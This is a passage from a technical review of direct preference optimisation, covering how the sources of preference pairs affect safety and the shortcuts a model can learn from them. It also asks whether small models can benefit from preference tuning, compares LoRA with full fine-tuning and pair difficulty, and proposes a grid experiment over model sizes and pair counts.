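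| Source of chosen and rejected responses | Llama 3.1 8B, judged by GPT-4o | Average of six models, judged by GPT-4o | Average of six models, no refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 16% | 14% | 54% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 30% | 22% | 36% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 27% | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-4o over the model's own | 56% | 54% | 77% |
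| Larger open model over the model's own | 50% | 55% | 85% |
| Dataset's chosen response over the model's own | 64% | 57% | 86% |

For the top two rows, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. With UltraFeedback prompts, the data sources gave nearly equal results on general tests such as MMLU, so a developer who looked only at those tests could miss the difference in safety.

Each of the bottom three rows has one fixed source for the chosen response and another for the rejected one, so these rows are closer to the single pairs of Curci and colleagues than to a diverse pool. With GPT-4o as the chosen source, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier separated chosen and rejected responses with almost no overlap. In the 11-model pool, any model could write either response, and attacks succeeded less than half as often on average.

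Training on a model's own responses avoids the shortcut more simply, because the same model writes both responses in each pair, so $p_c$ and $p_r$ are equal until the reward model makes its selection. The two studies may be consistent if the number of models matters less than whether the identity of the model that wrote a response predicts its label. Identity doesn't predict the label when one model writes both responses, and predicts it strongly when one model always writes the chosen response and another the rejected one. A large pool of models falls in between because responses from stronger models are still chosen more often.

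The advantage of the model's own responses over the pool is less certain than the harm from fixed roles. The pool does better on the refusal-phrase measure, although that measure also counts harmless answers as successful attacks. With 100 requests per model, some of the individual gaps could also be due to chance.

To find the shortcut, Wang and colleagues matched the average length of the two responses, cleaned up their format, or matched their relevance to the prompt. The success rate was 51% with the dataset's own chosen responses, and 49%, 60% and 53% respectively after these changes, so none of the three features was the main cause by itself. The sycophancy results suggest that such repairs can fail because two generators may differ in ways that no list of visible features captures.

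Chosen and rejected responses can be too hard to tell apart as well as too easy. Across the six models, safety was best when a classifier could separate them moderately well. When it could hardly separate them, the pairs probably contained little consistent information about safety. The same problem may explain why on-policy data failed in the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, where most pairs contained two refusals. A less cautious model writes both refusals and harmful answers, so the reward model can label pairs whose responses really differ.

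## Is there a model size below which preference tuning fails?

DPO can improve a model with only 1 billion parameters, but the result depends on the data. An OLMo 2 model of that size gained nearly five points when trained on judged responses from many models, while single-pair data did not improve it. Delta learning succeeded on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* makes the most explicit claim of a lower limit. After a sonnet experiment with a few hundred preference pairs, Feng and Yang concluded that preference tuning becomes effective only when the model and the dataset are both large enough. They trained only GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, so they could not tell how a larger model would have performed. But they also ran DPO on the same model with about 283,000 pairs on a different task,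 and that result counts against a limit set by model size alone.

### Pairs made from right and wrong labels

In this second task, the model decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. A small layer added to GPT-2 scores each of the two labels. The correct label is the chosen response and the wrong label is the rejected one. The table gives accuracy on about 40,000 held-out examples.

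| Training | Best checkpoint | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | Epoch 9 of SFT | 89.87% |
| DPO only | Epoch 7 of DPO | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | Epoch 9 of DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | Epoch 5 of DPO | 90.05% |

DPO after SFT gained 0.18 points over SFT alone, which is too little to trust. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.15 points, and Feng and Yang ran each setting once and chose the best checkpoints on the same examples they used to measure accuracy. In the second row, DPO without any SFT taught a 124-million-parameter model the task almost as well as SFT did.

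This is a special case, however, because with two labels the DPO loss is nearly the same as the SFT loss. Let $z$ be the score of the right label minus the score of the wrong one. The SFT loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$. Feng and Yang's DPO loss, as printed, has no reference model, so it is $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$. The two losses are identical when $\beta = 1$. Feng and Yang used $\beta = 0.2$, which changes only the weight of each example in the gradient.

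| $z$ | Model's view of the right label | Weight under SFT | Weight under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Almost certainly wrong | 0.993 | 0.146 |
| 0 | Undecided | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | Almost certainly right | 0.007 | 0.054 |

SFT weights the first example 148 times as heavily as the last, and DPO only 2.7 times as heavily. DPO therefore puts a larger share of its weight on examples that the model already gets right, but both losses push every example in the same direction. Adding a reference model would replace $z$ with its change since the start of training, which also changes only the example weights.

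Having only two labels also rules out likelihood displacement, because any probability the wrong label loses goes to the right one. Feng and Yang attribute the success of DPO without SFT to the similarity between the two training signals. The experiment shows that a small model can learn from the DPO loss, but it is poor evidence about whether it can learn to write better text.

The comparison of dataset sizes used only SFT, with accuracy rising from 78.7% on 2,830 examples to 88.7% on 283,000. Every DPO run on this task used the full dataset, so the experiment cannot establish the minimum number of pairs DPO needs.

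### Training all the weights or only a few

A model's size may matter less than how many of its weights training can change. Many of the experiments described so far trained adapters, most often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W_0$ is $d \times d$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$. The rank $r$ sets the number of trainable weights, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. In GPT-2, where $d$ is 768, a square matrix has about 590,000 weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains 12,288 weights instead, about 2% as many.

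On the paraphrase task, Feng and Yang compared LoRA at rank 8 with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight.

| | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.87% | 90.05% | 0.18 points |
| LoRA | 87.70% | 88.48% | 0.78 points |

Full fine-tuning was better than LoRA in both stages, and the choice between them mattered more than the choice between SFT and DPO. But the LoRA model gained more from DPO, which is not what we would expect if DPO needed a lot of trainable capacity. It may have gained more because it started lower and had more room to improve.

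Adding trainable weights did not reliably improve accuracy either. After three epochs of SFT, accuracy was 85.7% at rank 4, 86.3% at rank 8 and 85.2% at rank 16, compared with 89.2% for full fine-tuning. Feng and Yang suggest that the larger adapter had too few updates to use its extra weights. Another possible cause is that they kept $\alpha$ at 16, so the multiplier $\alpha/r$ fell from 4 to 1 as the rank rose. Either way, part of LoRA's deficit seems to come from how the adapters trained rather than from their limited capacity.

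The same problem may affect the sonnet runs behind the claim of a size threshold. The published settings for those runs list a LoRA rank of 8 and a DPO learning rate of 0.000005, a fortieth of the SFT learning rate for the paraphrase adapters. If the sonnet runs did train adapters, DPO may have barely changed the model.

In larger models, LoRA keeps most of the benefit of DPO. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two models on the easier half of UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. DPO raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 8.4% after SFT to 27.1% with full fine-tuning and 25.4% with LoRA. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 6.2%, 24.9% and 21.1%. LoRA therefore kept about 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning for Mistral and 80% for Llama.

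### Small models that DPO has improved

The smallest successful example is a medical model with 100 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) paired the right answer to each exam question with the wrong ones. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 37.0% after SFT to 38.4% after DPO, over three random seeds. Nearly half of this gain came from one test. On the hardest test, which has long clinical cases, accuracy after DPO was only 28.1%, compared with 25% for guessing.

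Rahman and colleagues emphasise that the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers grew 5.2-fold. They infer that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and did not supply missing knowledge. That is plausible, but the gap grew only from 0.10 to 0.54 nats. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the held-out loss ended at 0.661, barely below the 0.693 at which every DPO run begins. The training was very gentle, so the small gain may reflect how little it changed the model as well as the model's limited capacity.

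These pairs are again right and wrong answers to set questions. For open-ended text, the earliest evidence is the film-review experiment in the original DPO paper, which used GPT-2 large, with about 770 million parameters. At any KL divergence from the reference model, DPO's reviews were more positive than PPO's, even when PPO could use the true scoring rule. The researchers had switched to this model because their set-up's default wrote low-quality text, an early hint that the starting model matters.

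In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. For each prompt, the chosen response was the model's own most likely continuation, and the rejected response was a continuation steered towards toxic language. They made 24,576 pairs, but the held-out loss stopped improving after about 6,000. On 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3, so the drop in toxicity was not a result of the model becoming incoherent.

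*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) applied this recipe to four models, with the same number of pairs for each. It used a different toxicity classifier, so its scores for GPT-2 differ from the earlier ones. A rise in perplexity means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Reduction | Rise in perplexity |
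|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | 0.545 | 0.210 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.488 | 0.245 | 50% | 72% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.507 | 0.191 | 62% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.496 | 0.241 | 51% | 112% |

The smallest model, GPT-2, improved as much as the largest ones, with the least damage to its general ability. This is the clearest evidence against a general size limit, though the comparison favours GPT-2. The preference pairs seem to come from the earlier study, in which GPT-2 wrote the chosen responses, which would make them on-policy only for GPT-2. Avoiding toxic words is also a simple behaviour that a model can learn without new knowledge.

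General chat is a harder test. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave five models one epoch of SFT, then ran DPO on either the whole UltraFeedback training set of about 49,000 pairs or a random subset. The table shows results on AlpacaEval prompts. The first column of figures gives a judge model's average score for each SFT model, and the others give win rates against that SFT model.

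| Model | Score after SFT | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, random part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 2.5 | 73.5% | 76.6% (56% of pairs) |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 3.7 | 66.2% | 68.2% (52%) |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 4.4 | 67.1% | 64.0% (64%) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.5 | 78.4% | 75.9% (64%) |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 6.9 | 63.9% | 64.1% (64%) |

Preference tuning can clearly improve a small model, but the model may still perform poorly. The 410-million-parameter model had the second-highest win rate, and the strongest starting model had the lowest. These win rates compare each model with its own SFT checkpoint, so they measure improvement rather than quality. The smallest model's score rose only from 2.5 to 2.8 after DPO, which was still well below the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score before DPO.

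Developers also use such methods on small models. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) covers a model family that starts at 350 million parameters, and describes a set of length-normalised losses that includes DPO as a special case. The general form has an optional second term that depends on each response's own change relative to the reference model, not only on the margin between responses.

Together, these results make a general minimum size above about 400 million parameters unlikely. There may still be a minimum size for particular abilities. For example, no amount of preference data is likely to make GPT-2 good at competition mathematics, because the model would rarely, if ever, produce a correct solution for training to reinforce.

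### What the model can do before DPO

Larger models usually start out more capable, so an apparent effect of size may be an effect of starting ability. Comparing models of the same size that have had different training can separate the two. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) does this with four 7-billion-parameter models. Two are base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the other two are versions of them that have also learned to follow instructions.

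Each model was trained with adapters for 700 steps, using either SFT or DPO, on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with ranked answers. With 16 pairs per step, a run covers about 11,200 pairs. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval after training on the helpfulness data.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | No | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna, based on LLaMA-1 | Yes | 8.8% | 11.9% |
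| Mistral | No | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Mistral-Instruct | Yes | 8.1% | 15.3% |

DPO did worse than SFT on both base models and better on both instruction-tuned ones. The pattern held with a second type of adapter, and each setting was run with five random seeds. All four models have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the difference.

General knowledge does not explain the difference either. Before this training, the Mistral base model scored 59.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Mistral-Instruct scored 53.5%, yet DPO helped Mistral-Instruct. After DPO on the helpfulness data, the base model still scored 59.4% on MMLU, but because it lacked practice in answering instructions, its answers were only half as likely to win as after SFT.

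The paper's explanation is that DPO uses the model as its own reward model, and a base model is a poor reward model. The squeezing effect is another possible explanation, because a base model has been trained on little text in that format and assigns a low probability to both responses in a pair. The experiment does not distinguish between the two, but instruction tuning before DPO would help in either case.

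Some models need no such stage. GPT-2 medium became less toxic without SFT, but the chosen responses were the model's own most likely text. GPT-2 also learned the paraphrase task, in which the only possible responses were the two labels, by DPO alone. In both cases the model could already produce the chosen response. "Competence" is therefore best understood here as the ability to write responses like the chosen ones at least some of the time, and this ability depends on the task as well as the model.

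Weak models can also improve a lot once they have this ability. Of the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model wrote the worst answers after SFT, yet it improved in most comparisons. A low starting score may leave more room for improvement.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives results for two 3-billion-parameter models. DPO lowered SmolLM-3B's average score over eight kinds of task from 4.84 to 4.70 and raised Llama-3.2-3B's from 6.33 to 6.45, but both changes are small enough to be noise. ORPO, another preference method, also left SmolLM-3B at 4.70 but cut the Llama model's score to 2.12, even though that model had started with the higher score.

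### Pairs that are too hard for the model

Gao and colleagues propose that size affects which pairs a model can use. They define the difficulty of a held-out pair as the training step after which its $\beta m$ stays above 0.4. They ran DPO 40 times, with four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten training subsets for each. The models learned the same 300 held-out pairs in much the same order every time, so difficulty is at least partly a property of the pair.

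Checking every pair after every step would take too long on a full dataset, so they use held-out loss instead. They split the data in half, train a model on each half with DPO, and measure its loss on the other half. Three such splits give every pair three scores. In the 300-pair test, the ranking by loss correlated at about 0.93 with the ranking by learning step.

Removing the harder half of UltraFeedback and presenting the rest from easy to hard raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for the Mistral model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for the Llama model. Using half the pairs also halves the number of training steps, so stopping earlier could explain part of the benefit. However, Gao and colleagues tried higher and lower learning rates on a smaller dataset, and neither prevented the decline that began when training reached the hard pairs.

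To test the effect of size, researchers sorted a dataset of about 7,000 preference pairs from easy to hard and trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The win rate peaked after 64% of the pairs (about 4,500) for the smallest model and 81% (about 5,700) for the largest. These peaks are approximate because they come from curves fitted to ten runs per model.

If this is right, a smaller model benefits from fewer of the pairs but does not suddenly fail below a certain size. The best share grew by 17 percentage points as the model became 4.7 times as large, or about 8 points per doubling. If the same trend continued downwards, a 124-million-parameter model could still use roughly 29% of the pairs. Two model sizes are far too few for a real prediction, but they do not suggest a threshold near 124 million parameters.

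Wrong labels could also explain why some pairs are hard. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs and saw no improvement, from which they conclude that labelling errors are not the main cause. Their test rules out that most of those labels were wrong, but the labels could still be random, because reversing a set of labels that is half wrong leaves half of them wrong. The larger model's later peak suggests that at least some hard pairs contain something to learn.

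The Qwen models also differ in more than size. A 14-billion-parameter model has more knowledge and writes better answers before DPO, and this may make pairs easier for it. When Gao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on pairs ranked by a 3-billion-parameter model, the ranking still helped, but less than the 7-billion-parameter model's own ranking.

Zhang and colleagues reach a related conclusion by estimating each pair's influence, which they calculate as the dot product of the loss gradient on that pair and the average gradient on a validation set. A high value means that training on the pair should also lower the validation loss. In tests on models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, they divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately. Only the middle third steadily improved held-out loss. The lowest third made it worse,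 and the highest third improved it at first but then led to overfitting.

A faster approximation of this method chose somewhat different pairs for each model. The choices overlapped more between Pythia models than between model families, so pretraining, as well as size, seems to affect which pairs suit a model. With the selected 56% of the data, the 410-million-parameter model's win rate rose from 73.5% to 85.2%, compared with 76.6% for a random selection of the same size. Even the smallest model could use a large part of the dataset, and selecting suitable pairs helped more than training on the full dataset.

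### A grid of model sizes and pair counts

None of these experiments varies model size and the number of preference pairs independently over a useful range. Yang and colleagues varied model size but kept the number of pairs fixed. In the Qwen experiment by Gao and colleagues, the pairs also became harder each time their number increased.

The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing this, with five models and two dataset sizes, but the smaller set is always more than half the size of the larger. Averaged over the study's four chat tests, the 410-million-parameter model scored 0.7 points higher when trained on the random subset than on the full set, while the Llama model scored 2.8 points lower. For the other three models, the difference was about half a point or less. This could mean that larger models make better use of extra data, but the differences are too small and the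 models too different to establish this.

A better test would use a family of models all trained on the same text, such as Pythia. It could cover five model sizes (70M, 160M, 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B parameters) and four dataset sizes (125, 1,000, 8,000 and 64,000 preference pairs). Each pair would have its own prompt, and each smaller dataset would be a random subset of the next larger one. Each of the 20 combinations would need several random seeds and full fine-tuning, which keeps the share of trainable weights the same across model sizes.

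Each combination also needs its own learning rate and beta, because a small model with a badly chosen learning rate would look like one below the threshold. To separate the effect of the number of pairs from that of the number of steps, the researcher should train on the smaller datasets both for one epoch and for as many steps as the run on the largest dataset.

The comparison with SFT must also control for the amount of training. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) trained a 350-million-parameter model for two epochs with SFT but only one with DPO because of limited memory, so differences between the methods could come from the amount of training. In the grid, each DPO model should be compared with both its SFT starting point and a copy of that starting point given further SFT on the chosen responses for the same number of steps.

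The small combinations would add little compute. If the compute for a run is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of pairs, one epoch for all 20 combinations takes only about twice as much as the largest one alone. The longer runs on small datasets and the search for good settings would take more.

If there is a size limit, a model below it would gain nothing even from 64,000 preference pairs, while larger models would gain from far fewer. If every model starts to improve at about the same number of pairs, the limit comes from the data. If the number of pairs needed falls steadily as models grow, any single size threshold would be arbitrary.

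Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs would help explain a failure. If accuracy stays near 50% after training on 64,000 pairs, the model has not learned the distinction in the labels. If the model ranks well but its writing does not improve, it has learned the distinction but not how to use it, which points to a problem with the training rather than a lack of capacity.

To separate the effect of size from that of starting ability, the researcher should also save several checkpoints during SFT and start DPO from each. Some small models would then start with the same score as larger ones that had less SFT. If gains from DPO depend on the starting score and not the parameter count, a developer with a weak small model should improve its SFT before collecting more pairs. The researcher should run the whole grid on at least two tasks, such as avoiding toxic language and solving mathematics problems,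 because a model too small for one may be large enough for the other.
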